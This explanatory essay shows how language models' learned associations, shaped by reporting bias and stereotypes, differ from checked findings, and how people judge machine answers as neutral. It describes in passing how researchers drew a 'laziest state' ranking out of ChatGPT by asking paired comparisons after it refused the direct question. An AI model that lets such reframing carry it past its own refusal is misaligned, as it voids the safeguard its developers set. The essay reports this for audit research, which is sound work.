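# When people take an AI model's learned associations for findings about the world

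## What a learned association is and what a finding needs

A language model produces text by predicting the next word, which it learns to do from a very large body of text, its corpus. In the process, it learns links between words, groups and properties, called learned associations. For example, it links Paris with France, bananas with yellow, and bankers with men. Some of these associations match the world and others do not, but the model's answers are equally fluent either way. A reader can therefore mistake a pattern in the corpus for a finding, which is a claim that somebody has checked. Readers also make the opposite mistake and dismiss well-founded answers because a machine produced them.

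OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, declines to answer if a user asks outright which US state has the laziest people. Researchers at Oxford and the University of Kentucky got an answer by asking it to compare two states at a time. The chatbot's answers ranked Mississippi as the laziest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are annoying, but we have the best sandwiches and iconic branding* (2026). The comparison was a small part of an audit of over 20 million queries, which the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) summarises.

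The researchers suspect that ChatGPT named Mississippi the laziest state because of old prejudice against Black people and the Deep South. One of them, Matthew Zook, told the Washington Post that the more common a stereotype is, the more likely it is to turn up in a model. Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* points to another possible source, a "Couch Potato Index" that the Washington Post published around 2015, which ranked southern states laziest on things like television hours and the number of fast-food restaurants. If that guess is right, the answer is based in small part on real measurements, but of things like television hours and restaurants rather than laziness itself.

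### How a model acquires an association

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text with the next word hidden and gives every candidate word a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that came next gets a higher probability the next time. This exercise is repeated billions of times, and it rewards truth only so far as truth helps to predict text.

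Learned associations often do help. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, give the example "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy ___". Anyone who knows about shampoo expects "hair", and a model that has often seen these words together predicts it too. Linguists call it co-occurrence when two words or ideas appear near each other more often than they would by chance. Kauf and colleagues tested five models on 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in giving "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny", where both events are possible but one is more common. These models had learned a good deal from text about what is possible, but rather less about what is usual.

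The effect of co-occurrence can also be measured inside the model. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often pairs such as a country and its currency appear together in training text and how cleanly the model encodes the link between them. The correlations are weaker for how often each half of the pair appears on its own (0.66 and 0.59).

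After this first stage, developers tune the model by showing it examples of good answers and training it further towards the replies that people rate highly. Tuning shapes tone, helpfulness and what the model declines to answer, which is why ChatGPT turns down the direct question about lazy states. Tuning does not involve collecting evidence about people in Mississippi. The association can remain in the model even when it refuses the direct question, which is how the paired questions could reveal it.

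### A corpus small enough to count

A model can learn its training text perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Suppose the Norvale ferry sails 1,000 times a year, and that text contains 100 sentences about how those sailings went.

| Outcome | Sailings | Share of sailings | Sentences | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 950 | 95% | 2 | 2% |
| Late | 40 | 4% | 80 | 80% |
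| Cancelled | 10 | 1% | 18 | 18% |

A model that has learned this corpus well completes "The Norvale ferry was ..." with "late" about 80% of the time. That is exactly right as a prediction of the newspaper's next sentence, but it is twenty times the rate at which the ferry was actually late.

The gap arises because people write more per occurrence about some outcomes than others. If *w* is how often an outcome happens and *r* is the average number of sentences written about each occurrence, the outcome's share of the text is *w* × *r* divided by the sum of *w* × *r* over all outcomes. In this example, people write an average of two sentences per late sailing and about 0.002 per punctual one. Anyone who knew *r* for each outcome could divide it out and recover the true shares, but *r* can't be worked out from a count of sentences alone.

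Adding more text of the same kind would not change the share. With ten times as many newspapers, 800 of 1,000 sentences would be about lateness, which is still 80%.

Comparisons can go wrong too. Suppose a second ferry, the Estrel, is late on 200 of its 1,000 sailings but has no local newspaper. The corpus has ten sentences about it, five on lateness and five on punctuality. If a model trained on this corpus is asked which ferry is late more often, the text favors Norvale as the answer, because 80% of the sentences about Norvale are on lateness, compared with 50% for the Estrel. But the Estrel is late five times as often. A ranking of states built from paired questions can have the same error if people write about some states differently from others.

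### Reporting bias

The general name for the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens is reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the problem its standard treatment, some years before today's language models, for programs that collected general knowledge from text. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

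- "Murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times.
- "Was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times.
- Phrases like "my eyes" and "her eye" appear 18.5 million times. The same phrases with "spleen" appear 47,216 times.
- "Won the race" is over six times as common as "lost the race", though most races have at least as many losers as winners.

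Most of these examples rely on common knowledge about spleens and breathing, but Gordon and Van Durme had official figures for one of them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed once every 122,209 miles and aeroplanes once every 79.7 million, so a crash was roughly 650 times as likely per mile by motorcycle. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme did not try to estimate how widespread the distortion is, because that would require real-world frequencies for everything people write about.

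Text can misrepresent how common things are, and one explanation has two parts. People leave out knowledge they share with their audience, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, so nobody mentions "the man with two legs". They also write about what interests them, however rare it is. The balance between these habits varies by genre, so sports pages and encyclopedias distort in different directions. Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base, once inferred, for example, that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times that it contained were famous.

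Repetition is still some evidence for a claim. The program that Gordon and Van Durme used extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the reverse 126 times. In an earlier evaluation of 480 of the program's claims, human judges gave higher ratings to claims found at least twice than to those found once, but further repetition barely improved the ratings.

Text also holds clues to what it leaves out. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "both my legs hurt" implies that they normally have two legs. A learner that could use such clues would do better than one that counts adjacent words.

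### The colour of bananas

Colour is convenient to test because people can say what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 everyday objects comes in each of eleven colours, then compared the ratings with text and with the colours that models gave. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". Only 5.6% of the books' mentions of objects with one typical colour include a colour, compared with 20.3% for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. The models' colours matched the text more closely than they matched the human ratings.

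*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) ran the test on much larger models than these. For objects with a single typical colour, picking whichever colour the books mention most is right 43.9% of the time, and none of the small models beat that. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored 82.3%, and Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion, scored 80.8%. Without the examples, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and PaLM 53.0%. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its answers matched the book counts slightly less and human judgment considerably more.

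The reason size helped is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may use longer passages than the two- and three-word phrases in the counts, or may learn that "most bananas are" goes with a different colour than "a banana". Either explanation would fit the idea that the clues were already in the text.

The word "overcome" needs qualifying, though, because the benchmark for colour was what people believe. Those beliefs are reliable for bananas, which everyone has seen plenty of, but beliefs about how diligent Mississippians are are not a reliable guide to the truth. A model that moves from reflecting what people write to reflecting what they believe gets closer to the facts only where those beliefs are accurate.

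### What the 2025 and 2026 results add

Newer work does not support a general rule that scale removes reporting bias. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that handle both images and text. People caption a photo "at the game today!" and leave out how many people are in it or who stands to the left of whom. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection of about two billion captioned images, actually describe a spatial relation, while the word "black" appears in 3.2%. On tests of counting, spatial relations, negation and before-and-after reasoning, open-source models scored on average 54 points below people. More data, larger models and translated captions did not close the gap, but training on captions from writers told to include the missing information did help.

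Kamath and colleagues also explain why colour was the easy case. "Black" looks much the same on a shoe and a horse, so a model can learn it from one and apply it to the other, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common. Even for colour, *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) links bias in four smaller, recent open models to gaps in training frequency. A gap one standard deviation larger was associated with 5.7 to 9.3 times the odds of bias. But frequency alone was a weak predictor of which cases would go wrong, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

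The evidence on events is mixed. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested models without tuning on deliberately hard comparisons between possible and impossible sentences. In the hardest condition, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. For example, "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" could get a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer", because brakes are associated with cars. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

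Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the models' internal states instead of relying on their output probabilities. They averaged the difference between the states for, say, probable and impossible sentences, and used the resulting direction to sort new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, this method sorted sentences at least as well as the output probabilities did, sometimes much better, and it also worked on misleading pairs like the brake and explorer sentences. So a model can encode a distinction that its word predictions blur, and a poor answer to one phrasing is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

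### Five things an answer may reflect

An answer like "Mississippi" can reflect the world, what people write, what people believe, tuning and the wording of the question. These influences enter at different points. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a stack of layers, each inheriting from the one below: the world of texts, the corpus, tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the application around it and the live conversation. The five influences correspond to those layers roughly as follows.

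| What the answer reflects | Where it enters | In the case of the laziest state |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Texts by people who observed something; the application, if it looks up data | Television hours behind an old ranking |
| What people write | The world of texts; the choice and filtering of the corpus | How often writers pair Mississippi with laziness |
| What people believe | The world of texts; the judgments of raters during tuning | Stereotypes about the Deep South |
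| Tuning | Examples, ratings and rules after the first training | The refusal to answer directly |
| The wording | The system prompt and the conversation | Two states, the word "lazier" and a demand to pick |

The corpus differs from the full range of existing texts because somebody selects what goes into it. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a large web corpus whose filter for harmful content also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people. People can make the opposite mistake too, and take a finding for a learned association. When a chatbot's application layer connects it to a database or a search engine, it can return a current measurement. Dismissing that as "just what the model absorbed" is wrong, because the measurement came from the connected source.

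Different models often agree, and it is easy to read too much into that. *StereoTales* (2026) tracks associations about social groups across 23 models and finds many, both harmful and harmless, that all 23 produce. It attributes the overlap to shared training data. If that is right, a second chatbot that also answers "Mississippi" adds little evidence, just as a second newspaper adds little when it prints the same agency story.

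Tuning can change an answer while the evidence stays fixed. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had models from OpenAI and Anthropic work out which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant also drew a chip and reported its colour, and the model had to state how reliable that report was. The researchers varied only the description of the participant. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the participant was described as Black and 9% when the participant was described as white. When it did assess the report, it rated the Black participant as slightly more reliable. Arnold and colleagues attribute the refusals to assess the report to tuning against the use of race. They did not compare tuned with untuned models, so the link is an inference,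 but the models' justifications support it because they cite impartiality.

The wording of a question can lead a model to answer even when no evidence for an answer exists. In *Never tell an AI you’re from Naples*, Kayser-Bril (2026) had four open models rank European cities by the intelligence of their residents through paired comparisons. Stockholm and Vienna came near the top and Naples near the bottom. Kayser-Bril then asked for the "applestogliggogistest" cities, and all four models gave answers, although this is a made-up quality that no one has observed, written about or held beliefs about.

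### What makes a claim a finding

A finding is a claim backed by an observation or check that could have come out differently. To find the laziest state, researchers would have to define laziness, measure it in every state by the same method, and accept the result even if Mississippi ranked in the middle. The chatbot's answer isn't tested this way. If everyone in Mississippi began working twice as many hours tomorrow, the model would still give the same answer until someone retrained it on text that reflected the change.

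Many of a model's answers pass on findings that other people made. When a model gives the boiling point of water, its association between "water" and "100 degrees" reliably reflects measurements made long ago in laboratories. The finding belongs to the people who made those measurements, and a reader can look for it, whereas with "Mississippi" there may be no finding to look for.

Models also make findings of their own. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ steps. Since the 1960s mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to roughly 2.37, and many of them thought the limit was 2. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that multiplies very large grids in about *n* to the power 2.25 steps, and outside researchers have re-proved it. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so the limit is exactly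 9/4 (2.25), as Andreas Maier (2026) reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The result on the exponent is available in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can check step by step against fixed rules of logic.

Here the learned association differed from the finding. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion in the literature would have answered 2, but the proof establishes 9/4. Even a reader who distrusts OpenAI and has no idea how the model found the argument can rely on the proof, because a flawed step would have failed in Lean whoever wrote it.

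No proof checker like Lean can verify claims about people. "Lazier" has no agreed formal definition, and logic cannot supply the evidence for it, which lies in how people live. An outcome that the model does not control can serve as the check instead. In a further experiment, Arnold and colleagues scored the models' trust over twelve rounds and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records had fallen below 0.02 in four of five configurations. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate had roughly doubled the refusals.

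The matrix proof may well have begun with associations too, such as which techniques tend to work on which kinds of problem. That does not weaken the proof, because checking it does not depend on where the idea came from. Likewise, a chatbot's answer about Mississippi could prompt somebody to measure working hours there, and the evidence for what they reported would then be the measurement.

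## Do people take machine answers as neutral?

Someone who reads "Mississippi" in a chatbot's answer may rely on a general belief about machines, rather than on anything about Mississippi, to decide what kind of statement it is. The belief is that machines have no opinions, feelings or interests, so what they produce must be objective. Researchers call this rule of thumb the machine heuristic. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim used it in 2019 to explain why some people would rather give personal information to a computer than to a person.

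The idea that machines are neutral is older than computers. *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) connects it to "mechanical objectivity", a term that the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison use for the belief that photographs and X-rays show nature without human interference. The idea often works as a rule of thumb. A bathroom scale doesn't change its reading to please its owner, and a language model has no personal dislike of Mississippi, but some of the people who wrote the text it learned from may have disliked the state.

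"Neutral" can mean that a machine has no motives, or that its output does not lean towards any group or view. A language model can lack motives and still give answers that lean heavily. The distinction matters because experiments that ask people about prejudice get different results from those that ask about fairness or accuracy.

### Does an "AI" label raise trust?

Two recent experiments found that an "AI" label on a claim did not, on average, make people believe it more. It should have if people simply trusted machines more than they trusted other people.

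Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes the first study, which tested fact-checking. Researchers including Sundar showed 291 US residents news headlines in simulated social media posts, with labels crediting the fact-check to either an AI system or human checkers. Some participants also saw evidence that contradicted the post, some saw a note about suspicious wording, and some saw no explanation. Overall, they trusted the AI and the human checkers about equally. They assumed AI was accurate and objective, which raised their trust, but they also thought it lacked human judgment, which lowered it. Mengqi Liao, the first author, thinks these opposing beliefs cancel out, and that this is why earlier comparisons gave inconsistent results.

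The participants also trusted AI more to scan posts for telltale wording, and humans more to piece together evidence from several sources. By that standard, people should trust humans more than AI to judge which state is the laziest.

An average of zero can result from people leaning strongly in opposite directions, so it helps to measure how strongly each person believes in the machine heuristic. *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026) measured this in 233 people. Each saw a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot, and rated how credible, objective, biased and accurate it seemed. The profile label made no significant difference, but people who believed more strongly in the heuristic rated the tweets as more credible, objective and accurate, and less biased.

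People who held the belief more strongly tended to give higher ratings in general, not specifically to the bot, so the belief may partly reflect how trusting a person is. A difference between bot and journalist appeared only among the strongest believers, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards. With only 233 people split between two kinds of profile, the experiment would miss a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread) about half the time, so it rules out a large effect of the label but not a modest one.

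### What chatbot users believe

Experiments with tweets and labels don't closely resemble how people use chatbots. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. It asked them to share their screens and talk through what they were doing. The interviews show the reasoning behind a belief but not how common it is.

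Many of the Indian interviewees in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* saw chatbots as neutral aggregators. One called them "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to avoid the one-sided opinions of officials and news channels, believing that combining many sources gives a neutral result. An American interviewee said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". Several people wanted to escape the bias of the mainstream media, though the models' training text includes a great deal of mainstream media.

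The library comparison is misleading because a chatbot blends its sources into a single answer, in proportions that depend on how much people wrote. A library keeps its books separate, so a visitor can see that forty of them take one view and two another. Only one interviewee raised this blending, and wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each source, in case it was 70% Fox News and the rest CNN.

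Interviewees also tended to treat links as proof. They would hover over the list of sources, recognise some respectable names and assume that the text matched them. One American said that because "you can always double check if you want to", there was no need to. Some people assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages, as a person would before citing them.

When interviewees did check an answer, it was usually because the answer contradicted their existing views or because a mistake would have serious consequences, as with legal rights. One Indian interviewee checked whether ChatGPT's answers on gold prices "match [their] thinking". This habit catches some errors, but it misses those that match a stereotype the reader already holds. The most common way of checking was to ask a second chatbot, which adds little when both have learned the same associations.

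Other interviewees worried about bias. One called chatbots a black box and suspected they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest. CNTI found that the interviewees were divided and that people on both sides knew little about how chatbots work.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. Among those who had used a chatbot for political information, 87% found it accurate and 62% thought it politically neutral. These people had chosen to use a chatbot, so the figures probably overstate trust in the wider public. Even so, more than a third of them saw a political lean.

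General opinion of AI is much less favourable. *Survey Finds Americans See AI as Comparable to Humans* (Dellinger, 2026) reports a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which 39% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and only 9% thought it does more good than harm. Among people aged 18 to 29, 47% saw more harm. But someone can think AI is bad for society and still believe an answer it gives, so surveys of this kind are weak evidence of how readers treat a particular claim.

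### When an algorithm produces the disparity

The assumption of neutrality matters most when the output ranks or sorts people. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) compared people's reactions to human and algorithmic decisions that disadvantaged women or a racial group. People were less likely to see the algorithm's decisions as biased, both in the general population and among members of stereotyped groups.

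Bonezzi and Ostinelli trace the difference to people's belief that an algorithm applies its rules without regard to individual circumstances, and so must treat everyone equally. This belief makes algorithms look fair when people are worried about discrimination. In medicine, other research has found that it puts patients off, because they fear that an automated provider will overlook what is unusual about them.

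A rule applied to everyone can still disadvantage one group. Amazon built a tool to screen job applicants, and it marked down any résumé containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon dropped the tool and says it never used it to evaluate applicants.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that perceiving less bias led people to endorse the stereotypes behind the discrimination and made them less willing to act against it. A calculation with invented numbers shows why perceiving less bias can lead people to endorse the stereotypes. Suppose a company turns down far more women than men. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the women were less qualified, and puts the chance of bias at 60% for a human recruiter and 20% for an algorithm. For simplicity, assume that the two causes are independent and that either is enough to produce the gap.

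- With a human recruiter, the chance of a gap is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68, so the chance that the women were less qualified, given the gap, is 0.2 / 0.68, or 29%.
- With an algorithm, the chance of a gap is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36, so the same chance is 0.2 / 0.36, or 56%.

The reader has the same evidence about the women in both cases and makes no arithmetic error. The difference comes entirely from the belief that algorithms are rarely biased. A reader who thinks a chatbot cannot be prejudiced may reason the same way about Mississippi and conclude that the answer must contain some truth.

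Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies of how people react when an algorithm discriminates. In the first, 230 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An outside audit had found that the first screening stage systematically rated women lower. Half read that a human resources specialist had done the screening, and half that a self-learning algorithm had. Another 770 people read almost the same story and rated their outrage. Participants gave all their ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

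| Rating | Human specialist | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 25 | 51 |
| Motivated by prejudice | 72 | 54 |
| Discriminatory | 89 | 80 |
| Outrage (second group) | 73 | 61 |

Participants rated the algorithm twice as objective as the human, but its score of 51 was only the middle of the scale. They also gave it 80 for discrimination. The heuristic softened their judgment considerably, but they still took account of what the story described.

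The difference in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues accounted for perceived prejudice, which suggests that people were less angry because they saw less ill will. Participants could reasonably see the algorithm as neutral in the sense that it had no motives, but the women's applications still went no further.

Five further experiments on race, age and gender found the same gap in outrage, ranging from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The gap was smallest in the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population. When the screening favoured women, people gave a company less credit if an algorithm had done it (42) than if a person had (51). They were also less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

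Bigman and colleagues found that, among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI were more prone to this mistake. Those who rated their knowledge as low were equally outraged by human and algorithm, while those who rated it as average or high were less outraged by the algorithm. The sample is small and the knowledge self-reported. Perhaps people who know that software has no intentions find it odder to be angry with it.

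In their third study, Bigman and colleagues asked participants who had read about the discrimination whether men are statistically better at maths than women. Agreement averaged 20 out of 100 whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated, which is hard to reconcile with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's stereotype finding. It does not overturn that finding, because this was a single exploratory question about a stereotype that many people would hesitate to endorse openly. Still, the evidence that people see less prejudice in algorithms is considerably stronger than the evidence that they then believe the stereotype.

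### When people judge the machine more harshly

A good deal of research suggests that people don't take machine answers as neutral. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed people profiles of loan applicants, each with an assessment of whether the applicant would repay. They told some participants that a statistical model had made the assessments and others that a human analyst had. In half of the conditions, the assessments were biased against women. Apart from the label, participants saw the same applicants, assessments and outcomes.

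People rated the model as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret than a human who had supposedly made identical assessments. The gap appeared after a single mistake and widened when the mistakes were biased against women. People judged an unbiased model about as favourably as a biased human.

This result does not necessarily contradict Bigman and colleagues, because someone can believe that a machine bears no ill will and still think it does its job badly. The two experiments gave people different information and asked them different questions. Readers of the hiring story learned about one pattern of discrimination and said how angry they were and how much prejudice they saw. The loan participants watched errors happen, one applicant at a time, and said whether the assessor did the job well.

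The hiring studies show a little of the same harshness. In the third study, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company for screening applicants with an algorithm (24 out of 100) than with a specialist (11), and they thought it less acceptable. After they read about the discrimination, outrage at the company rose to 65 with the algorithm and 60 with the specialist, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people who are already angry about the use of an algorithm may end up no more forgiving than anyone else.

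Organisations do not reliably escape responsibility by handing decisions to software. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by an official. However, they held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had.

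People can prefer a machine to make a decision and then dislike what it decides. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes a study of how to redistribute money, in which about 60% of participants chose an AI over a human to decide. They then rated the AI's decisions as less fair and less satisfying.

In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, Celiktutan and colleagues (2024) ran nine experiments with over 6,000 people. In one, participants rated how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings, which showed a star rating and a host's name. The names were chosen to be distinctively Black or white, according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* Across the experiments, people saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their choices than in their own decisions, even when the two sets were identical.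 They saw as much bias in the algorithm's decisions as in those of other participants.

This is largely because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, and participants treated the algorithm like another person. They were also more willing to correct the algorithm's decisions than their own, so an algorithm that reproduces people's learned prejudices can, under the right conditions, help them see those prejudices.

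### Whether people notice a lean

People must notice that a system is biased before they can object to it, and they notice bias more readily in its results than in its training data. In *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025), 769 people across three experiments looked at a prototype that recognises emotions in faces. The researchers varied the race of the people in its training pictures. Participants mostly judged the system by its performance and did not take a skewed training set as a sign of bias. Black participants were more likely to see bias when every unhappy face in the training data belonged to a Black person. Sundar, who also worked on this study, told Penn State that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't".

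People can also react to bias without recognising it. In the hiring experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet*, participants could edit a biased system's scores for job candidates. Many did, but much as people edit the scores of a system that makes random mistakes. Those with warmer attitudes towards the group the system disadvantaged seemed more likely to notice the pattern, and they corrected more of the bias.

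Both experiments give some reason to doubt that users will spot learned associations in a chatbot's answers. Users rarely know what is in its training data, and each sees only a few of its answers.

Some people have an idea of whose view a machine represents, although they may never have put it into words. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026), in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 459 Americans which racial group they associated with six technologies, such as AI, a chatbot, a robot and a self-driving car. On average, participants chose "White" for 72% of the technologies. Because a list of races encourages people to choose one, the researchers gave another 465 people an empty text box. This group still named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were "White". Dolan (2026), in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence,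 study finds*, reports that the answers did not depend on the participant's own race.

People who associated AI with Whiteness also trusted its recommendations more. That correlation doesn't show what caused it, but another part of the research changed the system's description directly. When the researchers described a system as trained on data from Black and Latino adults, participants gave it less intellectually demanding work than an identical system described differently. They made no such distinction between a system trained on data from white adults and one whose training data was unspecified, so they treated data from white adults as the default. People who think a chatbot has no point of view may be attributing the majority's point of view to it without noticing.

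### How far the trust is justified

Believing a chatbot can still be reasonable. Luettgau and colleagues tested this in trials with 2,858 people in the UK. In the main trial, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again.

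People who researched a topic got better at telling true statements from false ones, and they improved about as much with a chatbot as with a search engine. The improvement was 0.26 on the researchers' scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02, with a margin from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished sooner, in about 18 minutes rather than 20. In a second trial, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to go along with whatever the user already believed, and users still learned about as much.

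Luettgau and colleagues tested models from 2024, not the newer kind that searches the web. This makes their result more relevant here, because the answers must have rested largely on what the models had learned from their corpus. Learned associations were enough because people have studied these four topics at length and published the results, so the corpus contains many findings. Participants who dismissed such answers as mere patterns would have missed about as much knowledge as if they had refused to use a search engine. The trial does not show how the same models would have done on questions that nobody has studied.

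An answer can also be factually accurate without being neutral. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and two colleagues gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two little-known events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968. Some read the Wikipedia entries, some read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a plain request, and others read summaries that GPT-4o was told to give a liberal or conservative slant. The AI summaries were all factually accurate but differed in tone, framing and emphasis.

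*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people's views on related issues such as strikes averaged 3.47 after they read Wikipedia and 3.57 after they read the plain AI summaries, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The difference is 2.5% of the scale's range. Karell calls the effects modest and expects there would have been none for well-known events such as the September 11 attacks, on which people have already made up their minds. The slanted summaries also shifted readers' views, though the conservative version mainly affected people who were already conservative.

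The researchers take the gap between Wikipedia and the plain summaries as a sign of a slant in the model. But the comparison can show only that the two texts differ, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise and nobody has a perfectly neutral account of a strike to compare them with. Still, the shift happened with accurate texts and a neutral request, so a reader who checked every fact in the summary would have found no errors.

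Small effects could add up over many conversations, as Karell points out, but this experiment did not test that. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* provides some evidence from other systems. It describes experiments in which people became more biased after working repeatedly with biased AI systems, including a popular image generator. They tended to underestimate how much the system had influenced them.

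### When people assume neutrality

Whether people see a machine as neutral depends a lot on who the alternative is. Pethig and Kroenung reviewed 17 earlier studies and found that people usually prefer to rely on humans. They then ran three studies with 1,107 participants in all. In the first, unemployed women chose who would evaluate their chances of finding work, and they were more likely to pick an algorithm when the other option was a man than when it was a woman. In the third, the reason seemed to be that the algorithm looked more objective than a man. The women could prefer the algorithm without thinking it perfect, as long as it seemed less likely than the man to hold their gender against them.

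Thinking about people first can have a similar effect. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked people how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI or from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI seemed less problematic to people who had considered the human recruiters first, while people who had considered AI first became more critical of the humans. Someone who opens a chatbot because they are tired of biased newspapers has, in effect, considered humans first.

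People are most suspicious of a machine when they can see it make mistakes, as in the loan experiment, or when its answer contradicts what they believe, as in the CNTI interviews. The answer "Mississippi" gives them neither reason for suspicion, because nobody measures laziness, so they never see the ranking proved wrong, and anyone who has heard the stereotype will find the answer familiar. A chatbot can also easily look impartial compared with the alternative source, a person with opinions about the South.

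The same habits can lead people to doubt well-founded answers. A mathematician who expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2 would have been suspicious of a model that answered 9/4, and might have seen the model make an arithmetic mistake earlier in the same conversation. Neither the expectation nor the mistake would have been a reason to reject the proof.

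## Checking whether the question produced the answer

Anyone who gets a surprising answer from a chatbot can test it without looking anything up, by changing the question in ways that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. Each kind of change can expose a different cause of the answer.

| Change to the question | What a different answer points to |
|---|---|
| Repeat it word for word in a new conversation | Chance, because most chatbots choose words partly at random |
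| Swap the order of the options | A preference for a position in the list |
| Reword it, or turn it round ("harder-working" for "lazier") | The pull of one word, or a habit of answering "no" or of agreeing |
| Allow "neither" or "there is no basis for an answer" | A choice that the model made only because it had to |
| Ask in another language | Differences in what people write in each language, or in the translation |
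| Ask other models | One developer's choice of data or tuning |

Repeating a question in the same words is the easiest of these checks but the least informative, because a model can consistently give one answer to one wording and the opposite answer to another.

An answer that passes all of the checks is stable, but it can still be false. A model trained on the Norvale newspapers would complete the sentence about the ferry with "late" in almost any wording. Failing a check is a reason to give an answer less weight, but not to believe the opposite, because a clumsy question can make a model err on a subject it otherwise handles well.

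### Swapping the options

Suppose a model has to choose between A and B. It picks A in 90% of runs when the question lists A first, but in only 40% when the question lists B first, so it favours whichever option comes first. The average is 65%, which looks like a moderate preference for A and doesn't show the effect of the order.

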